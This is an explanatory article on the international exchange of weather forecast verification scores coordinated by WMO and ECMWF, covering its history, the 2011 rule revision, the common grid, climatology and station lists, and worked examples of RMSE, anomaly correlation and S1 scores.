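# The international exchange of weather forecast verification scores, and what it offers AI model evaluation

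## What the exchange is and how it began

A small number of weather centres run computer models that forecast the atmosphere over the whole globe, many days ahead. Each centre later compares its forecasts with the actual weather and calculates scores that measure the errors. Since the 1980s, these centres have computed a set of these scores by common rules and shared them every month. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, sets the rules. In 2011 it made one of the participants, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the lead centre that gathers and publishes the results.

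ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification* gives two purposes for the exchange. The first is to give forecasters the consistent information they need about the quality of the products they use. Many of them work in national weather services that take their global forecasts from another organisation's model. The second is to show the centres that produce the forecasts where other centres do better, so that they can improve.

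### From observations to a forecast

In numerical weather prediction (NWP), a computer starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere, uses the equations of physics to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this step until the forecast covers several days. The English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson first tried the method in 1922, and its basic principles have stayed the same since, says Sami Niemelä in the Finnish Meteorological Institute's *Weather model* (2016).

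Weather forecasting begins with observations from ground stations, ships, aircraft, satellites and radiosondes, the instrument packages that weather balloons carry up through the atmosphere. Next week's weather over one country depends on today's weather elsewhere, so national services have to pool their observations. According to WMO's history of data exchange, the organisation's founding convention of 1947 made this pooling one of its central purposes, and the World Weather Watch, which began in 1967, greatly strengthened it.

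Observations alone give an incomplete picture because they are dense over some land areas but sparse over the oceans. A centre therefore takes a short forecast from its previous run as a first guess and corrects it where new observations differ from it, giving more weight to the more reliable observations. This produces the analysis, the centre's best estimate of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at every point of a global grid. Each centre uses its own model and selection of data, so two centres start their forecasts for the same day from slightly different estimates of the atmosphere.

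The model runs forward from the analysis. The lead time is the interval between the start of the run and the moment being forecast, so a forecast that starts at noon on Monday and describes noon on Thursday has a lead time of three days. A deterministic forecast is a single run that gives a single future. Small errors in the analysis grow during the run, so centres also produce ensemble forecasts, which are many runs from slightly different starting conditions. If 30 of 50 runs predict rain in a town, the centre can put the chance of rain there at about 60%. Ensembles need their own scores, and WMO has a separate lead centre for them. The older part of the exchange covers deterministic forecasts.

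### Comparing the forecast with the weather

In meteorology, verification means measuring how well forecasts matched what happened. *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide from CAWCR, summarises a 1993 essay in which Allan Murphy, a pioneer of the field, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast has consistency if it reflects the forecaster's best judgement, quality if it matches the weather, and value if it helps somebody make a better decision. The exchange measures quality, which a forecast can have without value, for example if it is perfect but arrives too late to act on.

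Verification also requires a definition of what happened, and there are two main candidates. A centre can compare its three-day forecast with the analysis it makes three days later. This gives a value at every grid point, including over the oceans, but the same model helped produce both the forecast and the analysis, so both may contain the same error. The centre can instead compare the forecast with readings from balloon-borne radiosondes. Simmons and Hollingsworth (2001), in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, call this the more independent check, but note that the balloons go up mostly over land and that, where stations are few, the score can change because some have stopped reporting.

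The most familiar quantity in these comparisons is the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure has dropped to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. It is usually above five kilometres. A map of this height shows the large ridges and troughs that steer the weather below. Forecast errors in it are measured in metres.

Two scores recur throughout the history of the exchange. The first is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and analysis over all points in the region and the period. Squaring makes large errors count for more. A forecast that is wrong by 10 metres everywhere has an RMSE of 10 metres, while one that is exactly right over three quarters of the region and wrong by 40 metres over the rest has an RMSE of 20 metres, even though the average error is the same. Simmons and Hollingsworth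 report that the RMSE of ECMWF's one-day forecasts of 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere fell from 13.4 to 9.1 metres over four years.

RMSE is a poor way to compare forecasts across regions or seasons, because errors can grow larger where the weather varies more. Anomaly correlation avoids much of this problem. It subtracts climatology, the long-term average for that place and time of year, from both the forecast and the analysis, then correlates the two patterns of departures from average. The score is 1 when the patterns agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. Without the subtraction, a forecast would score well just for predicting that the poles are colder than the tropics. Simmons and Hollingsworth use anomaly correlation to compare the two hemispheres, which they cannot do simply with RMSE. However, a forecast with the right pattern at half the right strength still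 scores 1, so it is useful to look at both measures.

### Why the centres needed common rules

Almost every step above involves a choice, whether of region, season, lead time, variable, reference data, climatology or score. A centre that makes all these choices itself can nearly always find a combination that makes its forecasts look good, even without being dishonest. For example, a centre that serves Europe will naturally report on Europe, and one that has just improved its use of satellite data will want to show results for the southern oceans.

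Figures from Simmons and Hollingsworth show how much the choice of reference data can change a score. In the year to August 2001, five-day forecasts for the southern hemisphere by the Met Office, the British weather service, had an RMSE of 72 metres against analyses. Against radiosondes, the same forecasts had an RMSE of 53 metres for runs starting at midnight Universal Time and 57 for runs starting at noon. The radiosonde figures are lower because most southern stations lie away from the belt over the Southern Ocean where the weather varies most, so the hardest part of the hemisphere to forecast has little effect on the average. A centre that printed its radiosonde figure next to a competitor's analysis figure could seem to lead by 15 metres or more even if its forecasts were no better.

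Common rules prevent a centre from making these choices to its own advantage. Each centre still verifies its own forecasts, but it has to report the same scores as every other centre, including those on which it does badly.

### From trial comparisons to a monthly routine

In the 1970s researchers were already comparing small batches of forecasts from several models. WMO's part began with its Commission for Atmospheric Sciences (CAS), which was responsible for research. Under CAS, Lennart Bengtsson and Antti Lange compared forecasts for the northern hemisphere in 1979–80. One library dates their report, *Results of the WMO/CAS NWP data study and intercomparison project* (Bengtsson and Lange, 1981), to 1981, and another catalogue dates it to 1980. The project continued for some years. A later report with the same title (Lange and Hellsten, 1983) covered forecasts for 1983. Other writers date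 that report to 1984, which seems more likely because it covers a whole year's forecasts.

These were research projects, and each report covered a fixed past period. The permanent exchange came through a different body, the Commission for Basic Systems (CBS), which at the time oversaw WMO's operational observing networks, telecommunications and forecasting centres. CBS set standard procedures for computing the scores, and the centres began to exchange results routinely.

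The exact start date is harder to establish. Simmons and Hollingsworth say that centres exchange statistics monthly under WMO "following a pilot study by Lange and Hellsten", but do not say what year this was agreed. Their graphs use exchanged data from January 1989 onwards, so the routine began between the pilot study and that month. The first participants are also uncertain. The graphs show ECMWF, the Met Office and the American centre now named the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), but Simmons and Hollingsworth chose the two national centres because their performance came closest to ECMWF's, so others may well have taken part from the beginning.

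Each centre averaged its scores over all forecasts for dates in a given month and e-mailed the averages to the other centres in a fixed plain-text layout. Centres still did this in January 2011, when WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification* (2011) met in Montreal to plan a replacement.

Even so, the monthly e-mails built up a record that no centre could have produced alone. Using about twelve years of these scores, Simmons and Hollingsworth showed that the errors of three rival systems had fallen together. For the northern hemisphere, ECMWF's four-day forecasts in 2001 were about as accurate as its three-day forecasts had been ten years earlier. Centres also used the comparison in their own reports. ECMWF's *Verification statistics and evaluations* for 2000–2001 devoted a large part of its section on deterministic forecasts to other centres' results.

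The same data also show that the early exchange was far from a controlled test. NCEP sent scores for runs starting at midnight and ECMWF for runs starting at noon. The set of radiosondes that report differs between the two hours, and Simmons and Hollingsworth found that this complicated the comparison of the two centres over the southern hemisphere. ECMWF also waited several hours longer than the others for late observations before making its final analysis, which looks like an unfair advantage. Simmons and Hollingsworth reply that ECMWF forecasts with an earlier cut-off suggest the gap came mainly from the forecasting systems themselves. Their defence is reasonable, but both are ECMWF scientists, and readers who had only the monthly averages could not have checked it.

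By the late 1990s the exchange had become the model for other kinds of forecast. Institutes had started publishing seasonal outlooks online, often for the same areas and often contradicting each other, and users had little information on how good any of them were. WMO's *Expert Meeting on Implementation of GDPS Centres* (1998) noted that the sharing of quality information was far less developed for these outlooks than for weather models. The experts recommended a pilot exchange with only a few scores, enough to be meaningful but few enough that most producers would take part. They also reasoned that agreeing on procedures would take as much work as agreeing on the scores. They wanted the exchange to be open to institutions outside the national weather services, since some producers were research institutes.

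Research comparisons also continued. The Working Group on Numerical Experimentation, which CAS ran jointly with the World Climate Research Programme, brought together model developers and the operational centres. The Japan Meteorological Agency had reported through the group every year since the early 1990s on how well global models predicted tropical cyclone tracks. Nine centres took part in 2010.

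### The revision of 2009 to 2011

In 2009 CBS asked its Coordination Group on Forecast Verification to review the standard and how centres were applying it. David Richardson of ECMWF and Marion Mittermaier of the Met Office presented the findings in 2011, in *The importance of standardised verification procedures for inter-comparison of global NWP model forecasts*. They reported that the procedures were less consistent than they could have been and that there were some outright errors. WMO updated its list of radiosonde stations every year, but centres had not always used the latest one, and each then dropped further stations through its own quality checks. Centres also transferred their forecasts to the common grid in different ways.

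The worst gap in the old rules was perhaps the lack of a common climatology. Anomaly correlation is calculated from departures from a climatological average, so the score depends on which average a centre uses. Richardson and Mittermaier scored three models for the winter of 2007–08 with both a climatology from the 1980s and a newer one, and concluded that the choice can have a large impact. For years, centres had therefore been exchanging scores under the same name that measured partly different things. A small lead in anomaly correlation may have come from an older climatology rather than a better model.

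The coordination group drafted new rules, with a finer grid and a single climatology for all centres. CBS endorsed them in November 2010, and the World Meteorological Congress, the assembly of all WMO members, approved them in 2011. ECMWF, the Met Office, the Canadian Meteorological Centre and the Japan Meteorological Agency were the first centres to adopt them. WMO planned to run the old and new exchanges in parallel from June to December 2011 or longer, and asked the Japanese agency to report how the change of climatology affected its scores. Without such an overlap, a jump in scores caused by a change of rules looks just like a jump in skill.

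The same Congress created the post of lead centre for deterministic forecasts and gave it to ECMWF, which had offered to do the work. Its main duty is to collect the scores and keep the procedures consistent. The choice was awkward because ECMWF was a competitor, the strongest one according to the figures in Simmons and Hollingsworth, and because Richardson, who chaired the coordination group's meeting in January 2011, was on its staff. But the plan gave every participating centre access to the others' statistics as well as its own, so the other centres could have noticed if ECMWF treated one of them unfairly.

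The exchange still covered only the upper air, but most people care about temperature, wind and rain at the ground. In October 2014 a CBS expert team agreed a draft standard for surface scores, with ECMWF again collecting them.

### The rulebook

The rules are in WMO publication No. 485, now titled *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*. For most of this history it was called the *Manual on the Global Data-processing and Forecasting System*, after WMO's name for its network of forecasting centres. Older documents, and some web pages still in use, give the former title with the same number. The current edition, WMO (2023) with an update in 2024, has a section on verifying products and on the performance of the centres. ECMWF directs participants to appendix 2.2.34 for the detailed procedures.

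WMO's *Manual on the Global Data-processing and Forecasting System* (2010) is part of WMO's Technical Regulations, and its wording carries legal weight. Where the text uses "shall", members must do their utmost to comply. They must also tell WMO's Secretary-General in writing that they intend to comply, name any practice from which they deviate, and give at least three months' notice of a change. Where the text uses "should", WMO urges members to comply, but they need not report it if they don't. CBS drafted most such rules as recommendations, and Congress or the Executive Council, which meets between congresses, turned them into regulations.

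This distinction mattered in the revision because, when CBS endorsed the new verification procedures in November 2010, it also agreed that some essential parts it had previously only recommended should become mandatory. WMO cannot force a national weather service to compute an anomaly correlation, but a member that refuses to follow a "shall" has to say so in writing, which makes the refusal visible.

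## Agreeing on variables, regions, reference data and grid

The procedures for deterministic forecasts take up only a few pages of the Manual. They are appendix 2.2.33 in the 2024 update of WMO (2023), but ECMWF's page for participants still gives the old number, 2.2.34. The numbering shifted when WMO deleted an earlier appendix, and 2.2.34 in the updated edition now contains the rules for ensembles.

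WMO wanted procedures that give the key information about a forecast and are as easy as possible to carry out. Every participating centre must therefore send a mandatory set of scores, and should send a further recommended set if it can. Before computing any of them, a centre has to know which quantities, regions and forecasts to score, on what grid and against what data.

### Variables, regions and times

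The mandatory variables describe the atmosphere at a few standard pressure levels. The 850 hPa level is about 1.5 kilometres above the sea, and the 250 hPa level about ten kilometres, near the jet streams.

| Variable | Outside the tropics | In the tropics |
|---|---|---|
| Height of the pressure level | 850, 500 and 250 hPa | 850 and 250 hPa |
| Temperature | 850, 500 and 250 hPa | 850 and 250 hPa |
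| Wind | 925, 850, 700, 500 and 250 hPa | 850 and 250 hPa |
| Pressure at sea level | Mandatory, against analyses only | Not on the list |

The recommended set adds relative humidity at 850 and 700 hPa everywhere. Outside the tropics, it also adds height, temperature and wind at 100 hPa, which is usually in the stratosphere.

WMO does not justify each entry on the list. According to WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2012), the group that revised the rules agreed that centres should in principle verify every variable they are obliged to distribute, but it was less sure that this was scientifically feasible for all of them. The tropical list is probably shorter because the 500 hPa ridges and troughs that matter in Europe or North America are weak near the equator.

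Centres score these variables over nine regions. Three large ones together cover the globe: the northern hemisphere from 20°N to the pole, the southern hemisphere from 20°S to the pole, and the tropics in between. Each covers about a third of the Earth's surface. Four smaller boxes cover North America, Europe with North Africa, Asia, and Australia with New Zealand. The last two regions are the polar areas beyond 60° latitude.

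The European region runs from 25°N to 70°N and from 10°W to 28°E, so it includes Helsinki but not Kyiv. Grid points on a boundary count as inside. This matters for the northern polar region because the common grid has a row of points exactly on its boundary at 60°N. Weighted by area, that row makes up about 9% of the region, so a centre that left it out would be scoring a noticeably different region from everyone else.

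The polar regions are a late addition, requested by the Working Group on Numerical Experimentation and a WMO panel of polar experts. When the coordination group met in January 2011, it had just finished the new rules and did not want to reopen them, so it asked centres to try out the polar scores first. The Met Office and ECMWF did so, and in May 2012 the group agreed to add both regions.

Each centre scores its forecasts from midnight and noon Universal Time every day and keeps the two sets of scores separate. Scoring both removes the old mismatch between NCEP's midnight runs and ECMWF's noon runs. A centre that runs its model at other hours sends scores for those runs and labels them. Scores are mandatory at every 24 hours of lead time up to 240 hours, or to the end of the forecast if it is shorter. WMO also recommends scores every 12 hours.

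Even at the minimum, a centre that forecasts ten days ahead must score about 2,000 combinations of variable, region, lead time and start time every day, if all eight regions outside the tropics use the longer list of variables. This counts only the comparison with analyses, and most combinations need several scores. Twelve-hourly lead times would double the number of combinations.

### The common grid

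Global models use grids with different spacing, so the centres first have to convert their fields to a common grid. Since the revision, this has been a regular grid of about 29,000 points, spaced every 1.5° of latitude and longitude, or 167 kilometres at the equator. The earlier grid had a point every 2.5°, about 10,500 in total.

This is coarse compared with the models themselves, and deliberately so. WMO lists the considerations behind the choice:

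- The models in the exchange have different resolutions, and the grid has to suit all of them.
- A model cannot properly represent a feature as small as one of its own grid cells. It needs several cells to draw a ridge or a trough, so a fair test looks at larger features than the grid spacing suggests.
- Anomaly correlation needs a climatology, and climatologies come only at certain resolutions.
- Older forecasts had less detail, and a comparison with them works only on a grid that both old and new forecasts can fill.
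- A finer grid costs more computing time.

The way a centre moves its fields onto this grid also affects the score. Suppose four cells of a fine model grid surround one point of the common grid, with forecast heights of 5,500, 5,504, 5,510 and 5,526 metres. A centre could take the value from the nearest cell, which might be 5,500 or 5,526, or it could average the four and get 5,510. It could also average over a much wider area, which would flatten the ridges and troughs. A smoother forecast usually has a lower RMSE, so a centre that averaged over the wider area would gain an advantage without forecasting any better.

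WMO therefore requires a method that keeps the features the common grid can represent and adds no further smoothing. Centres whose models store values on a grid use area-weighting, which gives each point of the common grid the average of the finer model cells that overlap its area, weighted by how much of each cell lies within that area.

Other models store a field as a sum of waves of different lengths. For these, WMO prescribes truncation at T120, which means the centre drops all waves shorter than a set limit. The limit comes from the grid, which has 240 points on each circle of latitude. A wave needs at least two points, one for its crest and one for its trough, so the grid can show at most 120 waves around the globe.

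To compare forecasts with radiosondes, each centre uses the nearest point of its own model grid rather than the common 1.5° grid. A balloon measures the air in one place, and the nearest point of the common grid can be more than 100 kilometres away. WMO's *Coordination Group on Forecast Verification (CG-FV) Final Report* (2011) records that in January 2011 the coordination group suspected some centres were not yet following this rule.

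### The station list

The exchange needs a common list of radiosonde stations because the choice of stations affects the average error. The lead centre for radiosonde monitoring, a separate role from the one ECMWF holds for forecast verification, updates the list for each of the nine regions every year. A station qualifies if its data reach all the centres, are good enough and arrive regularly. WMO advises consulting all the forecasting centres, usually by e-mail, before the list becomes final. ECMWF then tells the centres when to start using it, so that they all switch together. It also keeps the old lists, which make it possible to trace a jump in the scores to a change of stations.

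Before the revision, some centres had used outdated station lists, and ECMWF tested how this affected scores. It scored its own forecasts for June to August 2008 against the stations on WMO's 2008 list, then against those on WMO's 2000 list. It did this for the height of the 500 hPa level over the northern hemisphere and for wind at 850 hPa over Europe. For wind, it also scored the forecasts against the 2008 stations using a different method of interpolating to the station.

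The forecasts are the same each time, so any difference between the curves comes from the scoring procedure. But Richardson and Mittermaier presented the results only as graphs and gave no numerical values for the effect of the station list.

An invented example shows how large such an effect could be. Suppose a region has 50 stations. The forecasts have an RMSE of 10 metres at 40 of them and 20 metres at the other ten, which are in remote places with stormier weather. Over all 50 stations the RMSE is 12.6 metres. If the new list leaves out five of the remote stations because their reports have become irregular, a centre that uses it gets an RMSE of 11.5 metres, while a centre with identical forecasts and the old list still gets 12.6.

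The 1.1-metre gap is about as large as a year's progress in the late 1990s, judging by the fall in ECMWF's one-day errors that Simmons and Hollingsworth reported. Real lists may well produce a smaller gap. But differences between the leading centres are often small too, and an outdated list could easily have hidden or created such a difference.

### The common climatology

ECMWF tested an old and a newer climatology on three models, using temperature at 850 hPa over the northern hemisphere for the winter of 2007–08. The newer climatology came from an ECMWF reanalysis, which is an analysis of many past years made with one fixed system. A reanalysis therefore avoids the jumps that appear in a centre's daily analyses whenever the centre changes its model.

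Because the test used three models, it could show whether the choice of climatology changes their ranking as well as their scores. Richardson and Mittermaier do not say whether the ranking changed, and again they give no figures. They warn of a large effect from the climatology but not from the station list.

All centres must now use the same climatology, which they download from ECMWF. For each day of the year, it gives separate averages for midnight and noon, along with the standard deviation and selected percentiles, which the ensemble exchange needs. The data are already on the 1.5° grid, so centres don't introduce new differences between them by interpolating.

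The first common climatology came from ERA-Interim, a reanalysis by ECMWF. Every other centre therefore measures its forecasts against an average made with a competitor's system. This probably gives ECMWF little advantage, because each centre subtracts the same average from both its forecast and its analysis, but a newcomer to such an exchange might reasonably ask whether it does.

Centres took time to apply the agreed rules. At the January 2011 meeting, the German, Canadian, Japanese and British centres and ECMWF reported how they computed the scores. These five were among the most experienced in the exchange, and all had to change something. By May 2012, a year after the World Meteorological Congress had approved the new rules, ten of the 14 centres in WMO's progress table had access to the common climatology, but only ECMWF was routinely producing the new scores in the new file format.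 Most of the others expected to follow between July and December 2012, and the rows for the Chinese, Brazilian and US Navy centres were empty.

### What the centres still do differently

The common rules leave two large gaps, both in the data used as a proxy for the truth. The first is that each centre compares its forecasts with its own analysis, and no two centres' analyses are quite the same. In January 2011 the coordination group noted that this part of the verification was therefore not standardized at all.

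If all centres are to use the same analysis, somebody has to produce it. If ECMWF's analysis became the reference, ECMWF's forecasts would share some of its errors and would look better than they are, mainly in the first days of the forecast. An average of several analyses would be fairer, though it would still favour the centres that contributed to it. Somebody would also have to make it available to everyone every day.

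The choice of analysis can decide a comparison of one-day forecasts but hardly matters by day five. Suppose that two centres' analyses of the 500 hPa height typically differ by 5 metres, and that a one-day forecast has an RMSE of 9 metres against its own centre's analysis. If the difference between the analyses is uncorrelated with the forecast error, the RMSE against the other centre's analysis is the square root of 9² + 5², or 10.3 metres, which is 14% higher. The RMSE of a five-day forecast would rise only from 50 metres to 50.2.

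The Met Office and the Japan Meteorological Agency studied how sensitive the scores were to differences between analyses, and in 2012 the coordination group asked ECMWF to put summaries of their results on its website. In 2011, Richardson and Mittermaier had listed a more ambitious plan to test scores with an ensemble of analyses, as a step away from using each centre's own. More than a decade later, the Manual still prescribes a centre's own analysis. This leaves some room for gaming, which is discussed in a later section.

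The second gap is in the observations. All centres use the same list of stations, but WMO also requires each centre to screen out readings with large errors. Screening is unavoidable because a single bad reading can distort the score. Suppose a centre's forecasts differ by 10 metres from each of 500 good readings, and one more reading is wrong by a kilometre. Without screening, the centre's RMSE would rise from 10 metres to about 46.

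WMO recommends that centres leave out values their own analysis system has rejected. Such a system typically rejects a reading that is too far from the model's first guess, so centres with different models will reject different readings. The practice is also circular, because a model's own forecasts affect which observations are used to test it. A correct reading from a badly forecast storm can be mistaken for a faulty one.

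Some centres also correct known biases in instruments, such as the warming of a sensor by sunlight. WMO tells them to verify against the corrected values, so two centres may use different values for the same balloon observation.

In January 2011, and again in May 2012, the coordination group concluded that there was no simple way both to keep out bad data and to make sure that all centres used identical observations. Between those dates, four centres (ECMWF, the Met Office and the Canadian and Japanese centres) had compared their station lists over five days, and the Japanese agency had studied the effect on scores. Five days were too few to settle much, so the group asked for exchanges of at least a month in summer and in winter, preferably July 2012 and January 2013, with daily scores and the lists of observations used.

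If only readings accepted by every centre counted, the centres would have to tell each other which readings they had rejected before anyone could compute a score. One very strict centre could also remove data from everybody's test.

WMO's more modest approach in the 2024 text is to recommend that centres compute scores for each radiosonde station separately. WMO also plans to phase out the exchange of regionally averaged scores against observations. Users can then pick the stations that all centres have in common and average the scores themselves, as they already do in the newer exchange of surface scores. This would remove differences between station lists, but not all differences in screening, because two centres can still reject different readings from the same station.

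### How the rules change

In May 2012 the coordination group made small corrections to the section of the Manual then in force and worked on a draft for a new edition, which it expected to take effect in 2014 or 2015. The 2024 text follows the draft in some respects and the older rules in others.

| Rule | In force in 2012 | Draft of 2012 | Text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory wind levels outside the tropics | 850, 500 and 250 hPa | 925, 850, 700, 500 and 250 hPa | 925, 850, 700, 500 and 250 hPa |
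| Relative humidity | Recommended at 700 hPa | Mandatory at 850 and 700 hPa | Recommended at 850 and 700 hPa |
| Lead times | Every 24 hours mandatory, every 12 recommended | Every 12 hours mandatory | Every 24 hours mandatory, every 12 recommended |
| Centres that run at neither midnight nor noon | May send scores for other hours | May send scores for other hours | Must send scores for other hours |
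| Scores for single radiosonde stations | No provision | No provision | Recommended |

WMO asked for more in 2024 than it did under the rules in force in 2012. It made two more wind levels mandatory and recommended a second humidity level. Humidity was not mandatory under the earlier rules, and 24-hourly lead times were already the minimum. Anyone who compares the 2024 text with WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012) will wrongly conclude that WMO relaxed its rules, making humidity optional and halving the number of lead times. The 2012 document is a stand-alone copy of the draft, and although it names the meeting it comes from, its heading does not mark it as a draft.

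WMO does not explain in its reports why the stricter proposals failed. Humidity varies over short distances and is hard to measure from a balloon, and the group had already doubted that verifying every variable was feasible. The 12-hourly lead times would have doubled the volume of scores when many centres had not yet implemented the previous revision.

Some smaller changes affect how well an outsider can check the scores. The 2012 rules called for a yearly table of the number of observations used each month, which could have revealed a centre that rejected an unusually large share of its data. The corresponding paragraph of the 2024 text omits this table. But WMO now asks centres to document their corrections to radiosonde data where possible, for instance in a technical report.

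The procedure's grid, interpolation rule and use of each centre's own analysis were the same in 2024 as in 2012, so a score from 2024 means roughly the same thing as one from 2013. WMO's *Invitation to the first Meeting of the Task Team on Reviewing NWP* (2024), a letter to six verification experts, acknowledged that the standard had gone years without an update. Meanwhile, WMO had raised the resolution of the forecasts that centres must distribute and added more variables. Forecasters therefore receive detail that the upper-air scores against analyses largely don't measure. On a 1.5° grid, two models that place the same front 50 kilometres apart can get nearly the same score.

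A finer grid would show such differences but would make new scores hard to compare with older ones. It would include more small features for a forecast to get wrong, so errors would probably jump in the month of the change even if the forecasts were as good as before. Centres could recompute older scores on the new grid only if they had kept the forecasts in enough detail, and the oldest forecasts never had that detail. Running both versions side by side for a time, as WMO planned to do in 2011, shows how large the jump is but does not make the scores in a 20-year series comparable.

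WMO updates some parts of the standard more often than others. It has to change the station list every year because stations open, close and become unreliable, and each change may shift the scores a little. The grid stays fixed for a decade or more and then changes in one step. This division seems sensible, since frequent small changes to the grid would leave no long series of comparable scores.

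A revision may be close, as a task team has been working on one since 2023. The agenda in WMO's *Task Team on Reviewing NWP Standardized Verification* (2025) covered global deterministic and ensemble forecasts and a new appendix for limited-area models, and it allotted half an hour to machine-learning models. The team planned to demonstrate the revised procedures during 2025, before asking anyone to adopt them.

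In July 2026 the responsible standing committee considered the team's report and proposed amendments to the Manual, according to WMO (2026). Amendments to the Manual were then on the agenda for the 23 to 27 November session of INFCOM, the commission that now does this part of CBS's former work. INFCOM does not make the final decision. Its 2024 amendments needed approval from WMO's Executive Council, which held its 2026 session in June. New verification rules are therefore unlikely to take effect before 2027, and a centre that sets up its scoring in December 2026 should work from the 2024 text.

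## Computing, averaging and putting error bars on the scores

The 2024 text lists the scores each centre has to send, and the lead centre's website gives the formulas. For most variables, WMO requires the mean error, the RMSE and, when a centre compares its forecasts with analyses, the anomaly correlation. For sea-level pressure, it also requires the S1 score. For wind, centres send the RMS vector error and the mean error in speed. WMO also recommends the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, regardless of sign) and two measures of how strongly a field varies.

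### Errors over a region

In the formulas below, f is the forecast value at a point, a is the analysed value, c is the climatological value and w is the weight of the point. Σ means the sum over all points in the region.

Mean error = Σ w(f − a) / Σ w

RMSE = √[ Σ w(f − a)² / Σ w ]

When ECMWF compares forecasts with analyses, it weights each grid point by the cosine of its latitude. On the common grid, the circle at 60° has as many points as the equator but is only half as long, so each of its points represents half as much area. Without weights, the rows from 60°N to the pole would make up 45% of the northern hemisphere score, although they cover only about a fifth of the region. In comparisons with radiosondes, all stations count equally, so areas with many stations dominate the average.

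Suppose a region has four equally weighted points. The forecast heights of the 500 hPa level are 5,560, 5,520, 5,480 and 5,440 metres, and the analysed heights are 5,540, 5,540, 5,460 and 5,460 metres. The errors are +20, −20, +20 and −20 metres. The mean error is zero because these cancel, but the RMSE is 20 metres.

If a forecast with a mean error of zero and an RMSE of 20 metres were 30 metres higher everywhere, its mean error would be 30 metres and its RMSE 36.1 metres. The squared RMSE always equals the squared mean error plus the variance of the errors, so here 36.1² ≈ 30² + 20². Anyone with the two mandatory scores can therefore work out how much of the error is a constant offset, which is often easy to correct, and how much varies.

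Wind has a direction as well as a speed, so its error is the length of the difference between two arrows. With F and A as the forecast and analysed wind vectors, the formula is:

RMS vector wind error = √[ Σ w |F − A|² / Σ w ]

Centres send both the speed error and the vector error of wind forecasts because a forecast can have the right speed but the wrong direction. For example, suppose the forecast wind blows due east at 20 m/s, while the analysed wind has an eastward component of 16 m/s and a northward component of 12 m/s. The analysed speed is also 20 m/s, so the speed error is zero, but the vector error is √(4² + 12²), or 12.6 m/s.

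The S1 score compares slopes in the pressure field, which drive the wind. At each point, a centre calculates the east–west and north–south slopes of the forecast and of the analysis. It adds the absolute differences between the forecast and analysis slopes in the two directions to get e, and adds the larger of the two absolute slopes in each direction to get g.

S1 = 100 × Σ w e / Σ w g

If the forecast pressure falls by 4 hPa between two neighbouring points and the analysed pressure falls by 5, then e is 1, g is 5 and S1 is 20. A perfect forecast scores 0, a flat pressure map scores 100, and a forecast with slopes of the right size but the wrong sign scores 200. Adding the same amount to the pressure everywhere does not change S1.

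### Anomaly correlation

After subtracting the climatology from the forecast and the analysis, a centre also subtracts from each set of anomalies its own average over the region. If f′ and a′ are the values that remain, the correlation is:

r = Σ w f′a′ / √( Σ w f′² × Σ w a′² )

Meteorologists also use a simpler version that omits the second subtraction. In the four-point example, with a flat climatology of 5,500 metres, both versions give 0.894. If the forecast is 30 metres higher everywhere, WMO's version still gives 0.894, but the simpler one drops to 0.743. Two centres that use different versions will therefore get different scores whenever a forecast has an overall bias. With WMO's version, the bias appears only in the mean error and the RMSE.

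The climatology makes an even larger difference in this example. Suppose the long-term average is 5,530 metres at the first two points and 5,470 at the other two, instead of 5,500 everywhere. The forecast and the analysis are unchanged, but the anomalies are much smaller:

| Point | Forecast anomaly, flat climatology | Analysed anomaly, flat climatology | Forecast anomaly, sloping climatology | Analysed anomaly, sloping climatology |
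|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | −10 | 10 |
| 3 | −20 | −40 | 10 | −10 |
| 4 | −60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |

With the flat climatology, the products of the anomalies add up to 6,400 and the sums of squares are 8,000 and 6,400. The correlation is 6,400 / √(8,000 × 6,400), or 0.894. With the sloping climatology it is 400 / √(2,000 × 400), or 0.447.

The score halves because the sloping climatology already includes most of the difference between the first two points and the last two. With the flat climatology, the forecast gets credit for predicting a slope that occurs in an average year. If the slope is normal for the season, 0.447 is the better measure of what the forecast added. But it matters most that every centre subtracts the same average, as the rules now require.

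The RMSE is 20 metres either way, since its formula contains no climatology. It is linked to the correlation through the strength of the anomalies. If s_f and s_a are the standard deviations of the forecast and analysed anomalies, then:

RMSE² = (mean error)² + s_f² + s_a² − 2 r s_f s_a

With the flat climatology, the right-hand side is 0 + 2,000 + 1,600 − 3,200, and with the sloping one it is 0 + 500 + 100 − 200. Both sums equal 400, the square of 20.

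This formula also shows how correlation relates to the size of the errors. Suppose a forecast has no mean error and its anomalies are as strong as the real ones, with standard deviation s. Its RMSE is then s√(2 − 2r). At a correlation of 0.5 the RMSE equals s, the same as from forecasting the climatological pattern every day. At zero correlation it is 41% higher, so a forecast with anomalies of realistic strength but no skill has larger errors than climatology. ECMWF tells its users that a forecast with a correlation below about 0.6 no longer places weather systems usefully. Its single control forecast typically falls to that level around day eight or nine, and the mean of its ensemble around day ten.

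### Measures of activity

WMO's two measures of activity are the standard deviation of the whole field and the RMS anomaly, which is the square root of the average squared departure from climatology. Centres compute both for the forecast and for the analysis. Richardson and Mittermaier reported that the 2011 revision added these measures to the exchange. They help to show when a forecast is too smooth, a fault that can lower its RMSE.

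In the example, the field's standard deviation is 44.7 metres in the forecast and 40 metres in the analysis, so the forecast is about 12% too active. The RMS anomalies are the same with the flat climatology, but 22.4 and 10 metres with the sloping one. Subtracting the sloping climatology removes the normal slope, which the forecast got right, so the forecast looks more than twice as active as it should be.

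For programming these formulas, the lead centre's current page is a better source than the 2012 WMO text, which defines the mean of the field as the weighted sum without dividing by the sum of the weights. With cosine weights, that would give a mean height hundreds or thousands of times too large.

### Scores at the ground

For surface temperature, humidity, wind and cloud, centres compute a mean error, a mean absolute error and an RMSE at each station. A model's ground is often higher or lower than the station, so WMO has centres correct the forecast temperature by 0.0065 degrees per metre of height difference. If the station stands 200 metres above the model's ground, the centre lowers the forecast by 1.3 degrees before scoring it. Centres score wind direction only when the observed wind is at least 3 m/s. The error between 350° and 10° is 20 degrees, but simple subtraction gives 340.

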